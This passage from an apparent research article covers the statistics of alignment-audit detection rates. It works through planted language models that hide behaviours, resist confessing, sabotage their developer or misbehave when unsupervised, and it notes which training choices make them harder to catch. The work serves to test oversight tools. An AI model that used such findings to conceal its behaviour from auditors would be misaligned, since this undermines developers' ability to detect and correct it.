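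Zhou and colleagues report that their tests sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. Twenty planted models are enough to show that an audit method is poor, but not that it detects 90 percent of problems. Zhou and colleagues also let evaluators choose their cases, but they note that results from deliberately chosen hard cases do not support conclusions about average performance. A detection rate is an average over a population of models, so a team that uses an open-ended test can stop whenever it likes but still has to draw each new planted model at random from that population.

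## Counting independent trials when runs and models are related

Three of four teams succeeded in the 2025 auditing game, but all four examined the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues describe its hidden objective as reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how answers are graded. The exact interval for 3 of 4, 19 to 99 percent, therefore applies only to how often such teams find that one objective.

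The game provides almost no evidence about other models. Even if all four teams had succeeded, that would count as one detection in one planted model, and the one-sided 95 percent lower bound for 1 of 1 is 5 percent. The teams also had different levels of access to the model, as Liu and Yang (2026) note in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, so they did not all test the same audit method.

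A team can't repeat the auditing game once it knows the answer. Researchers later replaced the human teams with automated agents, which can audit the same model hundreds of times. Repeated audits would narrow the interval for that one objective, but the lower bound on the detection rate for other models would stay at 5 percent.

Most audit studies use several planted models and several runs on each, so the number of independent trials is between the number of models and the number of runs.

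### The design effect

Suppose researchers audit each planted model m times, for n runs in total. If some models are easier to catch than others, runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The variance of the overall share of hits is then

[ p(1 − p) / n ] × [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

The first bracket is the ordinary binomial variance. The second is the design effect, which Qiu (2026) credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. It arises because each run shares a model with m − 1 other runs and has a covariance of ρ × p(1 − p) with each of them.

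Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information:

effective n = n / [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]

The table shows the effective sample size for 20 planted models.

| Runs per model | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 16 | 128 | 38 | 20 |
| No limit | 200 | 40 | 20 |

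The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of models divided by ρ, however many runs the researchers add. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, unlimited runs on 20 models are equivalent to at most 40 independent trials. Researchers could get the same effective sample size by training 20 more models and auditing each of the 40 once.

Ignoring the correlation can let a poor audit method pass. Suppose a team audits ten models three times each and gets 30 hits in 30 runs. If the runs were independent, this would support a claim of 90 percent, because a method with a true rate of 90 percent would get 30 hits only 4 percent of the time. But if the three runs on a model always agree, there are only ten independent trials. A method with a true rate of 90 percent would then get 30 hits 35 percent of the time, and the correct lower bound is 74 percent.

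### Why differing difficulty alone does no harm

The correlation comes from differences in difficulty. If each model has its own probability of being caught, then

ρ = (variance of those probabilities across models) / [ p(1 − p) ]

Suppose an audit catches half the models in a population 90 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent of the time. The average rate is 70 percent, the variance of the rate across models is 0.2² = 0.04, and ρ is 0.04 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.19.

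If the researchers draw 40 models at random and audit each one once, m is 1, so the design effect is 1 for any ρ and the ordinary binomial formula holds. If they instead draw ten models and audit each four times, the design effect is 1.57 and the 40 runs are equivalent to about 25 independent trials. If seven of the ten models happen to be hard, that affects 28 of the 40 results.

The conclusion changes if the researchers care only about the ten models they have. Each model's difficulty is then fixed, and the results vary only through chance in the audits themselves. An ordinary interval based on all 40 runs is valid for the average detection rate on those ten models, though slightly wider than necessary, but it isn't valid for any wider population of models.

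### How far coverage falls

Qiu measured the error from treating related problems as independent on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of school maths questions from templates. He repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from 100, 50, 20 or 10 templates and estimated a language model's accuracy from each set. The ordinary 95 percent intervals were about 13.5 percentage points wide regardless of the number of templates.

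| Source of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

When the 100 problems came from ten templates, a nominal 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy only about half the time. The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, so the 100 problems gave about as much information as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 13 independent ones.

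The last column uses a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates instead of single problems. Its intervals contain the true score more often, but still not often enough with ten templates, because ten groups give little information about how much groups differ. Qiu's other benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains programming tasks from 12 software repositories. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, the cluster bootstrap interval never contained the true score, because resampling a single group always returns the same group.

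The correlation was much lower on SWE-bench, at about 0.04 for a typical system. But ordinary intervals still had only 83 percent coverage when all 40 tasks came from one repository, because even a small correlation matters when the groups are large.

Bowyer and colleagues found similar failures in simulated data. They gave each group of questions its own success probability, scattered around an overall rate, and tried to estimate that rate. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which ignore the groups, did not reach the intended coverage. A textbook interval with standard errors adjusted for the groups also failed in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the intended coverage at every sample size.

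Two features of the simulation favour that conclusion. Results within a group were strongly correlated, at about 0.6 on average under the simulation's settings, and the Bayesian method assumed the same structure that generated the data. But the methods that ignore groups fail regardless of what the Bayesian method assumes, and Qiu saw the same failure in real results.

### Computing an interval for grouped runs

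Survey statisticians have a non-Bayesian method for such data, the Korn-Graubard method, though Bowyer and colleagues wrote that they knew of none readily available. The method puts the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) uses a modified version of it as one of two standard methods for comparison.

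Suppose a team audits ten planted models five times each. The audit catches seven models in all five runs, two models in four runs and one model in two runs, for a total of 45 detections in 50 runs.

The team first estimates the correlation by analysis of variance, which compares the spread between models with the spread within them. The share of hits on one model is s, and the number of models is G.

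between = m × (sum of (s − p̂)² over the models) / (G − 1)

within = m × (sum of s(1 − s) over the models) / [ G(m − 1) ]

ρ = (between − within) / [ between + (m − 1) × within ]

Here the first quantity is 0.189 and the second is 0.070, so ρ is 0.119 / 0.469 = 0.25. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2.0, and the 50 runs are worth about 24.8 independent trials. (The Korn-Graubard method normally estimates the variance directly from the spread between groups, which gives 23.8 instead.)

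The effective number of hits is 90 percent of 24.8, or 22.3. The Wilson formula and the Beta quantile form of the Clopper-Pearson formula both accept fractional counts.

The correlation is itself an estimate from only ten models, so the interval needs to be a little wider still. The usual correction replaces the normal curve's uncertainty with that of Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails when there are few groups. It multiplies the effective sample size by

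( t with n − 1 degrees of freedom / t with G − 1 degrees of freedom )²

For a one-sided 95 percent bound, the two t values are 1.677 and 1.833, and the effective sample size falls from 24.8 to 20.8.

| Treatment of the 50 runs | Wilson, two-sided | Clopper-Pearson, one-sided lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| As independent | 79 to 96% | 80% |
| Effective sample size | 72 to 97% | 74% |
| Effective sample size and t correction | 70 to 97% | 72% |

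Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested such corrections in simulations where each person had written several of the texts a classifier labeled. The intervals were accurate only with both corrections. In a trial with ten planted models, the effective sample size accounts for most of the change in the interval, but the t correction grows quickly as the number of models falls.

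The whole calculation takes a few lines of Python.

```python
from scipy.stats import beta, t

def grouped_lower_bound(hits, runs, models, rho, error=0.05):
    n_eff = runs / (1 + (runs / models - 1) * rho)
    n_eff *= (t.ppf(1 - error, runs - 1) / t.ppf(1 - error, models - 1)) ** 2
    k_eff = n_eff * hits / runs
    return beta.ppf(error, k_eff, n_eff - k_eff + 1)

grouped_lower_bound(45, 50, 10, 0.25)   # about 0.72
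```

The function assumes the same number of runs on every model. If the numbers differ, *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) gives a Wilson interval that in effect replaces m with the following quantity: square the number of runs on each model, add the squares, and divide by n. Uneven numbers can greatly reduce the equivalent number of independent trials. With a correlation of 0.5, ten runs on each of ten models are equivalent to 18 independent trials. If one model gets 64 of the 100 runs and the other nine get four each, the equivalent is fewer than five, because one model dominates the total. Averaging the ten models' hit shares, so that each model counts equally, raises the figure to about 16.

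#### When the data cannot show the correlation

If an audit succeeds in every run, both spreads are zero and the formula for ρ becomes zero divided by zero. Whether the runs are related then cannot be determined from the data. The safe choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count each model once.

The alternative is to take the correlation from earlier results. Qiu estimated it from a pilot with 15 other maths questions and widened the ordinary intervals by a factor of the square root of the design effect. This raised their coverage to between 93 and 98 percent on the sets drawn from 50, 20 and 10 templates, where the cluster bootstrap's coverage had fallen as low as 85 percent. A pilot with only six questions was much less reliable, and its predictions of the score's spread were up to 38 percent too low.

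The pilot and the test also shouldn't draw on the same source material. Qiu at first divided the templates within each difficulty level, then noticed that easy and hard templates often came from the same original question. Audit researchers could make the same mistake by estimating the correlation on some versions of a planted behaviour and applying it to other versions of that behaviour. A correlation measured for one audit tool also may not hold for another. On SWE-bench, the correlation ranged from under 0.01 to about 0.07 across systems that had attempted the same tasks.

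None of these corrections preserves the exact guarantee of the Clopper-Pearson interval. A team can keep the guarantee by reducing the data to one outcome per independently drawn model, for example by choosing in advance which run counts. It can still use the other runs to study how consistent the audit is.

### 72 runs on 24 clinical models

Liu and Yang faced this problem in a blinded test of planted flaws. Their models predicted death or disability after a stroke and were not language models, but the test had the same structure as an alignment audit. They trained eight clean models on data from a large stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a group of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had an implausible jump in risk at some value of a measurement.

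GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each model three times and could only query it for predictions. A program compared the audit reports with the planted flaws under rules fixed before the first run. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96 percent.

The three runs on each model always agreed. Astra found 23 of the 24 flaws in every run and missed the other in every run, so the estimated correlation between runs on the same model is 1.00, the design effect is 3 and the effective sample size is 24, with 23 detections.

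| Count used | Wilson, two-sided | Clopper-Pearson, one-sided lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 69 of 72 runs | 88 to 99% | 89.6% |
| 23 of 24 models | 80 to 99% | 81.7% |

Counting models, the result supports a claim that the detection rate is at least little more than 80 percent, whereas counting runs would make it appear to almost support a claim of 90 percent. Liu and Yang report the interval of 80 to 99 percent and state that the result rests on 24 flawed models, not 72 independent runs. The audit easily met their target of a lower limit above 50 percent by either count.

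The correlation estimate depends entirely on the one flaw that Astra missed. If one of the three runs on that flaw had succeeded, the same formula would give a correlation of 0.5 and an effective sample size of 36, and the lower limit of the Wilson interval would rise from 80 to 86 percent. A team that expects few misses should therefore plan from the start to count models, rather than try to establish from the data that the runs are independent.

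All three runs may have failed on the same model because its flaw was the smallest of the eight reversals, and repeating the audit did not make it easier to see. That flaw reversed an average effect of 0.29 on the model's risk scale, while the others reversed effects of 0.44 to 1.75.

The interval of 80 to 99 percent may be too narrow for some claims because the calculation treats the 24 flawed models as independent. They are copies of eight clean models, all trained on data from the same patients. One miss is too few to tell whether flaws in copies of the same clean model tend to be found or missed together.

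Liu and Yang applied the same correction to the problems that Astra reported. Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed. An ordinary Wilson interval would run from 57 to 63 percent. The corrected interval runs from 53 to 67 percent, more than twice as wide, because reports about the same model resemble each other.

### Runs, models or behaviours in AuditBench

AuditBench has more levels of grouping, because its 56 models include four for each of 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents that describe it. They combined each of these with two ways of training the model not to confess.

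Each set of tools was used in 896 runs, 16 per model. Two of these runs can share a model, only a behaviour, or neither. If an audit tool succeeded in all 896, the lower bound on its detection rate would depend on what counts as an independent trial.

| Unit | Number | Lower bound after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 896 | 99.7% |
| Models | 56 | 94.8% |
| Behaviours | 14 | 80.7% |

The right unit to count as a trial depends on the claim. Runs are the unit for a claim about these 56 models only. Models are a reasonable unit for a claim about new models trained to have the same 14 behaviours. For a claim about hidden behaviours in general, the unit is the behaviour, because testing a fifth model that flatters its users adds little information about whether the tool would detect a secret loyalty in another model.

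If each behaviour counts as one trial, AuditBench cannot support a claim that the detection rate is at least 90 percent, even with a perfect score, because that claim requires 29 independent trials. Training more models with the same behaviours would not solve this. If outcomes for models with the same behaviour had a correlation of 0.5, the 56 models would be equivalent to 22 independent trials, and a perfect score would give a lower bound of 87 percent. At that correlation, even unlimited models per behaviour would be equivalent to 28 trials, one fewer than the claim requires.

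#### Deducting the development models

Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of the models, covering six behaviours, to develop their tools. They used them to choose settings such as how strongly to steer a model's internal activations and which interpretability outputs to filter out. They made these choices by judging whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour, without running full audits. A tool may still do better on behaviours that its developers used to improve it, so a claim about new models should leave those behaviours out.

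Removing the 12 models leaves 44, and the lower bound after a perfect score falls from 94.8 to 93.4 percent. But the other 12 models with the same six behaviours are not fully new to the tools either. Removing all 24 leaves 32 models and lowers the bound to 91.1 percent. If the unit is the behaviour instead of the model, only the eight behaviours that played no part in development count, and the bound is 68.8 percent. These exclusions matter less for the basic investigator, which uses ordinary chat and none of the extra tools.

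#### How strong the correlation is

The basic investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of its 896 runs, and the published counts allow a rough estimate of the correlation between them. Even if the other 12 behaviours were all equally difficult, the earlier counts of 60 of 64 for animal welfare and 17 of 64 for deferring to users would imply a correlation of about 0.11 between runs on the same behaviour. The 896 runs would then be equivalent to about 115 independent trials.

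The true correlation is probably much higher. Sheshadri and colleagues write that the basic investigator also "reliably identifies" flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion. If this means 60 of 64 runs for each, the remaining nine behaviours must average only about 11 percent to give the overall rate of 35.5 percent. The correlation is then about 0.6 and the effective sample size about 23.

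| Assumed correlation within a behaviour | Effective sample size | Wilson interval for the rate of 35.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 896 | 32 to 39% |
| 0.11 | about 115 | 27 to 45% |
| 0.6 | about 23 | 19 to 56% |

The t correction for having only 14 groups would make the last interval slightly wider. Of the three intervals for this result, the widest is the most realistic guide to how the investigator would do on a new set of behaviours of the same kind.

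The training method also affects difficulty, so the four models with the same behaviour are not interchangeable, though in some cases they are very similar. For example, one behaviour is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Using a tool that makes the model write the user's next message, the investigator caught this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and in 14 of 16 on a model trained on conversations.

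All 56 models in the main results are versions of one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the sample size is one for any claim about how a tool would perform on other base models. The auditing game likewise had a sample size of one for hidden objectives.

### Caught in one run or in any of 16

With 16 runs per model, counting a model as caught if any run succeeds gives a valid detection rate, but for a 16-run audit, not a single run.

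The two rates can be far apart. One AuditBench model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the basic investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs. Its single-run rate on that model is about 6 percent, yet the model counts as caught under the "any run" rule. An audit with a true single-run rate of 1/16 would succeed at least once in 16 runs with probability

1 − (15/16)¹⁶ = 64%

The single-run success rate for deferring to users was 17/64, or about 27 percent. If every run had the same chance of success, the probability that at least one of the repeated runs would succeed would be over 99 percent. A developer could therefore report either 27 or 99 percent for the same investigator.

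The higher rate is useful only if someone can recognise the successful run. In a trial, the researchers compare each answer with the planted behaviour. An audit team working on a real model has no known answer to compare with, and 16 runs of ten predictions each would give it 160 predictions. The team would need a way to pick out the correct one, and it could pick wrongly. A fair test of a 16-run audit has to include this selection step and score only the final report.

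Sixteen runs on a model are also just one trial of a 16-run audit. After 1 hit in 16, the exact interval for the single-run rate is 0.2 to 30 percent. Under those two rates, the chance of at least one success in another 16 runs would be 2.5 percent and more than 99 percent, so the result leaves that chance almost completely unknown. Smaller groups of runs are easier to evaluate. If h of the 16 runs succeeded, the chance that a random selection of four includes a success is

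1 − C(16 − h, 4) / C(16, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For h = 1, it is 25 percent. Averaging this figure over all the models estimates the detection rate of a four-run audit.

That estimate still needs an interval that takes the groups into account, and the usual correction, widening the ordinary interval, works less well here. When Qiu scored a maths problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the widened intervals contained the true value only 85 percent of the time with 20 templates and 76 percent with ten. A simpler approach is to score each model once, as caught or missed by the whole procedure, and calculate the exact binomial interval using the number of independent models as the number of trials.

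Repeating an audit helps only if its result can vary between runs. In Liu and Yang's test, Astra's detection rate was the same for one run as for three runs combined, because it found each flaw every time or never. The AuditBench investigator was less consistent, so repeating its audits could catch models that a single run would miss.

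## Which models, hits and false alarms the rate describes

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, which is the chance variation in which models entered the trial and how each audit turned out. It applies to the population from which the researchers could have drawn their planted models. Suppose the lower bound for that population is 90 percent, but only half of the hidden problems a developer will meet resemble the planted ones. If the audit catches none of the other half, its overall detection rate could be as low as 45 percent. Testing more planted models could raise this lower bound to 50 percent at most.

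The interval also takes every recorded hit at face value, and it leaves out false alarms altogether.

### How the mix of models sets the rate

The most successful tool in AuditBench has a second language model write many openings for a text. The audited model continues each one outside its usual chat format, and the investigator reads the results. Sheshadri and colleagues report a success rate of 58.0 percent with this tool. For models that learned their behaviour from documents, the rate was 86.6 percent with the weaker of two kinds of training not to confess and 82.6 percent with the stronger kind.

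Those two groups average 84.6 percent and make up half of the 56 models. Since every model had the same number of runs, the rate on the other half, which learned from example conversations, must be about

2 × 58.0 − 84.6 = 31.4 percent

The figure of 58 percent describes neither half. It follows from including equal numbers of each. If a share w of the models had learned from documents, the pooled rate would be

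w × 84.6 + (1 − w) × 31.4

| Share of models trained on documents | Pooled detection rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 37% |
| 50% (AuditBench) | 58% |
| 90% | 79% |

If each of the 56 models counts as one trial, the Wilson interval for the 58 percent rate runs from 45 to 70 percent. The other two pooled rates fall outside this interval, although the mix behind either one could be closer to what developers face. A larger sample with the same 50:50 mix would only narrow the interval around 58 percent.

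Real hidden behaviours may resemble neither half. For each behaviour, the researchers generated 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. A tool that makes the model continue raw text may succeed partly because the model reproduces their content. Developers are unlikely to have trained a deployed model on thousands of reports about its hidden problem.

Comparisons between tools also depend on the mix of models. On models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. On a benchmark of only these models, the tool that looks best overall would show almost no benefit.

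### Requiring 29 models of each type

A developer who doesn't know which type of model matters can require the audit to pass on every type. AuditBench has four types, so to support a claim of at least 90 percent for each, the audit must catch all of 4 × 29 = 116 planted models. The 29 models of one type should each have a different behaviour to count as independent trials, but the same 29 behaviours can be reused for all four types.

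The team does not need a stricter confidence level for this combined claim. If the true rate is below 90 percent for even one type, that type's test alone keeps the chance of a false pass below 5 percent. It would need one if it tested four types and advertised whichever ones passed. If the true rate were exactly 90 percent for all four and the results were independent, at least one type would pass 18 percent of the time.

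The main drawback of requiring a method to catch all 116 models is that good methods usually fail. A method with a true detection rate of 95 percent on every type would pass only 0.3 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 99 percent would pass 31 percent of the time. Allowing two misses among 61 models of each type would let the 99 percent method pass 91 percent of the time, but that plan needs 244 models. A team that cannot test that many can still publish a separate rate and lower bound for each type, so that readers can judge the method by the type on which it does worst.

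### How much the training method matters

The gap between AuditBench's two halves could exist simply because some models show their behaviour more often than others. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless behaviours: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training until models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Then they tried to find the behaviours with tools that read a model's internal activations.

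Detection rates still varied widely with how a model had learned the behaviour. One of the tools, an activation oracle, is a language model that can answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using it identified the behaviour 41.1 percent of the time in models that the researchers had trained directly. The rate was 16.3 percent in models that had learned the behaviour from another planted model's conversations, and 5.6 percent when that other model had itself learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Behaviours that the researchers included in a model's original training data were also often harder to find than those they added afterwards. For the cake-baking models, repeating the training with the data in a different order changed little, so chance in the training run is an unlikely explanation.

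The ranking of training methods changed between behaviours and between base models, so researchers can't correct for the training method with a fixed factor. Szablewski and colleagues advise testing on models built in many ways and drawing few conclusions from any single one. They used models with only about a billion parameters and tested tools for reading activations rather than full audits, so the gaps could be larger or smaller in other settings.

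Training method is therefore another level of grouping, like behaviour or base model. For a claim about models trained in new ways, AuditBench provides at most four trials, one for each type of training. If an audit caught every hidden behaviour, the lower bound on its detection rate would be only 47 percent, and that bound assumes the four types are a random sample of the ways hidden behaviours arise.

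Wang and colleagues examined how training a model to show a planted behaviour affects the rest of the model. They propose that a model with a planted behaviour should also keep the base model's general abilities and produce equally natural reasoning and activations. Published models often do not meet this standard. One set of models, which had learned a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, scored 86 percent for chat quality and 47 percent for natural reasoning, relative to 100 percent for the base model. In one example, a model trained to answer only yes or no gave no reasons when asked to explain itself, which made the audit less successful.

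Damage of this kind can make a planted model harder to audit. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* with a tool that translates activations into words. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Wang and colleagues also examined their own models, which had demographic biases in medical reasoning. Among models with a racial bias, those with better medical accuracy revealed more words related to the bias (0.49). Among models with a gender bias, those with better chat quality revealed fewer (−0.40). These are correlations, and the quality scores are only proxies for realism, but the results give researchers a reason not to assume that unrealistic models always make an audit look better than it is.

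### Checking that the behaviour is present

A model with a planted behaviour is a fair trial only if the planting worked. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used a preregistered test to screen 13 of the AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller base model than the one in their main results. Only seven showed their behaviour clearly enough to pass.

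The audit method trains a small, random share of a model's adjustable parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should learn it more readily than a control, and all seven models did.

Detecting the planted behaviour in all seven models that passed the screen gives a lower bound of 65 percent on the detection rate, but only for models that would pass the same screen. Leaving out the other six models is reasonable, since an audit cannot find a behaviour that a model lacks, but the screen also removes models whose behaviour is present and hard to see. The bound also applies only to auditors who already suspect the right topic, because Kane and colleagues chose training examples related to each planted behaviour. Researchers who screen their models should do so before the audits begin and report how many they dropped.

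### Planted models and real concealed problems

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their planted models may be easier to catch than models with real problems. They instilled each behaviour through narrow fine-tuning, a short period of further training focused on that behaviour. They cite Minder and colleagues, who showed that such training changes a small part of a model's internal representations, which tools can read fairly easily. A problem that emerged over a model's whole training might leave a more diffuse trace. AuditBench models have also learned to resist a particular set of attempts to extract a confession, while a more capable model might find its own ways to avoid detection.

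But researchers can plant harder cases. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when their standing instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. They tried ten attacks on each model, such as writing the first words of its reply. The trained models revealed the misbehaviour no more often than matched clean models did. Nobody knows whether real concealed problems are hard to detect in the same way.

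Testing on problems that arose on their own avoids the question of whether planted problems are realistic, but few unplanted problems are available. Kane and colleagues tested a Gemma model that expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation and a Qwen model that claims to have run code when it has not. Their method distinguished both from the controls. Two detections in two models give a lower bound of 22 percent on the detection rate. Known problems are also a biased sample, because they include only those that someone has already found.

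Planted models are still useful because nobody can count an audit's misses without a known answer. To address doubts about realism, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody can say which kind of training best matches the difficulty of future models. Good results on several dissimilar types are better evidence than good results on one, but a confidence interval still doesn't cover the types that researchers left out.

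If planted models are easier to audit than models with real problems, we can learn more about the detection rate for real problems from a poor result than from a good one. Suppose an audit catches 10 of 20 planted models. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on its detection rate is 70 percent, and this bound also applies to real problems if they are at least as hard to find. A perfect score gives no useful upper bound, and its lower bound does not apply to harder problems. The argument fails if training has damaged the planted models in ways that make them unusually hard to audit. This is a good reason to run the quality checks that Wang and colleagues propose.

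### Hit rules and lenient judges

Because AuditBench counts a match with any of ten predictions as a hit, an investigator can succeed by luck. If each unrelated prediction had a 2 percent chance of matching the planted behaviour, ten independent ones would produce a hit 18 percent of the time. Researchers can measure how often accidental matches occur by scoring the reports on one model against the behaviours planted in others. Szablewski and colleagues ran such a check and found that accidental matches were very rare with activation oracles.

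The judge can make mistakes too, even though AuditBench's has instructions to reject vague predictions and accept only those that strongly imply the true behaviour. Let a be the share of true hits that a judge accepts and b the share of true misses that it wrongly credits. In the notation used here, the relationship in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) is

judged rate = a × p + b × (1 − p)

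Suppose the judge accepts every true hit but also counts a fifth of the misses as hits. A method with a true detection rate of 90 percent then has a judged rate of 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 92 percent. Its chance of a perfect score on 29 models rises from 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 percent, to 0.92²⁹, or 8.9 percent. With this judge, an audit needs 36 models without a recorded miss, instead of 29, to support a claim that the true rate is at least 90 percent.

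Solving the equation for p gives a correction known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

p = (judged rate − b) / (a − b)

The same formula converts a lower bound on the judged rate into one on the true rate. After 29 recorded hits in 29, the bound on the judged rate is 90.2 percent, so the bound on the true rate is (0.902 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 87.7 percent. Leniency inflates low rates more, because there are more misses that can be wrongly counted as hits. If AuditBench's judge were this lenient, its 58.0 percent rate would correspond to a true rate of 47.5 percent, and its 31.4 percent rate on models trained on conversations would correspond to 14 percent.

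An overly strict judge has the opposite effect. A method with a true rate of 99 percent has a 75 percent chance of passing the 29-model test if the judge makes no errors, but a 17 percent chance if the judge wrongly rejects one in 20 true hits.

Researchers have to estimate the correction's a and b from reports that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to choose which examples to label to shorten that interval. With few labels, the uncertainty is large. If people label 20 true misses and find that the judge credited four, the estimate of b is 20 percent, but its one-sided 95 percent upper bound is 40 percent. Using that bound in the formula lowers the result for 29 of 29 from 87.7 to 83.6 percent. The calculation now relies on two bounds that can each fail 5 percent of the time, so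 its guaranteed confidence is only 90 percent.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor. The formula divides by a − b, so if a judge accepts 90 percent of true hits (a) and 50 percent of misses (b), an error of 5 points in the judged rate becomes an error of 12.5 points in the corrected one. Researchers can in principle reuse one set of labels for several models, provided the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them. Its mistakes may differ across audit tools, since the judge could give more undeserved credit to a tool that leads to vaguer reports.

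In a trial of 29 models, people can read every report without knowing which audit method produced it. This is better than statistical correction and takes little work compared with training the models. Statistical correction is more useful for benchmarks with hundreds of runs.

### False alarms on clean models

An auditor who reports a problem in every model would pass any test that uses only models with planted problems. AuditBench is such a test. The researchers tell the investigator that its target has a planted behaviour, and instruct it to keep searching after it finds a likely candidate. Its success rate therefore measures how often it can name a behaviour it has been told exists, rather than how well it can tell a problem model from a clean one. Some tools might do badly at the second task, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that steering a model's activations towards honesty often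 made it report misalignment it did not have.

To measure false alarms, researchers need to mix clean models in with the planted ones and have the same auditor examine both without knowing which are which. The hit rule should first require the auditor to say whether the model has a hidden problem. The sample sizes are then the same as for misses, so bounding the false-alarm rate at 10 percent takes 29 clean models with no false alarms, or 46 with one. The saboteur audit had two clean models and no false alarms, which leaves the upper bound at 78 percent.

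It takes at least 58 models to support the claims that a method catches at least 90 percent of planted models and raises false alarms on at most 10 percent of clean ones. A method with true rates of 99 and 1 percent would classify all 58 correctly in 56 percent of trials. With rates of 95 and 5 percent, it would do so in only 5 percent.

Even a false-alarm rate of 10 percent may be too high in practice. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a hidden problem. An audit with 90 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms would flag nine of them along with 99 clean models, so only one alarm in 12 would be real. If the false-alarm rate were 1 percent, about half the alarms would be real. To support that lower rate, an audit would have to test 299 clean models without a false alarm.

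The clean models should go through the same kind of training as the planted ones, but without the planted behaviour. Otherwise an auditor could learn to recognise fine-tuning instead of hidden problems. In AuditBench, for example, an error in the training data made some models add an invented user reply to the end of their answers. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20 percent of the audit transcripts they scanned, almost all from models with the stronger training against confessing. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If the benchmark had used untouched base models as controls, an auditor could have identified many of the planted models by this flaw alone.

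Kane and colleagues built matched controls for their five toy models. For example, one model hid risks from users when it seemed unsupervised, and its control had learned to warn users whatever its instructions implied. Their AuditBench experiment used a weaker control, the unmodified base model. For a claim about clean models in general, repeated audits of one control count as a single trial, as they do with planted models.

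A "clean" model can have real faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove their base model's existing quirks, and they note that an investigator may report these instead of the planted behaviour. On a control model, such a report would count as a false alarm even if it were correct. Researchers therefore need to decide before the audits how they will check whether a reported problem can be reproduced, so that they can count confirmed but unplanted problems separately from false alarms.

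## Reading and reporting published detection rates

Readers can calculate an interval for any published audit that gives the number of planted models and the number caught. The intervals below are two-sided 95 percent Clopper-Pearson intervals unless otherwise noted. They assume that the planted models are a random sample, which is generous because researchers usually build or choose the models by hand.

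### Three overt saboteurs

Treutlein and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would detect a model that sabotages the company without trying to hide it. They made three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. They trained one on examples of blatant sabotage, such as deleting files, and the other two mostly on subtler examples. One of these two was also trained on invented documents that gave it a motive. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. One researcher, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the three saboteurs and two benign models.

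The researcher caught 3 of 3 saboteurs, which gives an interval of 29 to 100 percent and a one-sided lower bound of 37 percent. This result rules out a detection rate of 25 percent but not one of 50 percent, since a method that catches half of such saboteurs would catch all three one time in eight.

The counts do not firmly rule out guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right 3 percent of the time, and someone who knew that exactly three were saboteurs, but guessed which three, would do so 10 percent of the time.

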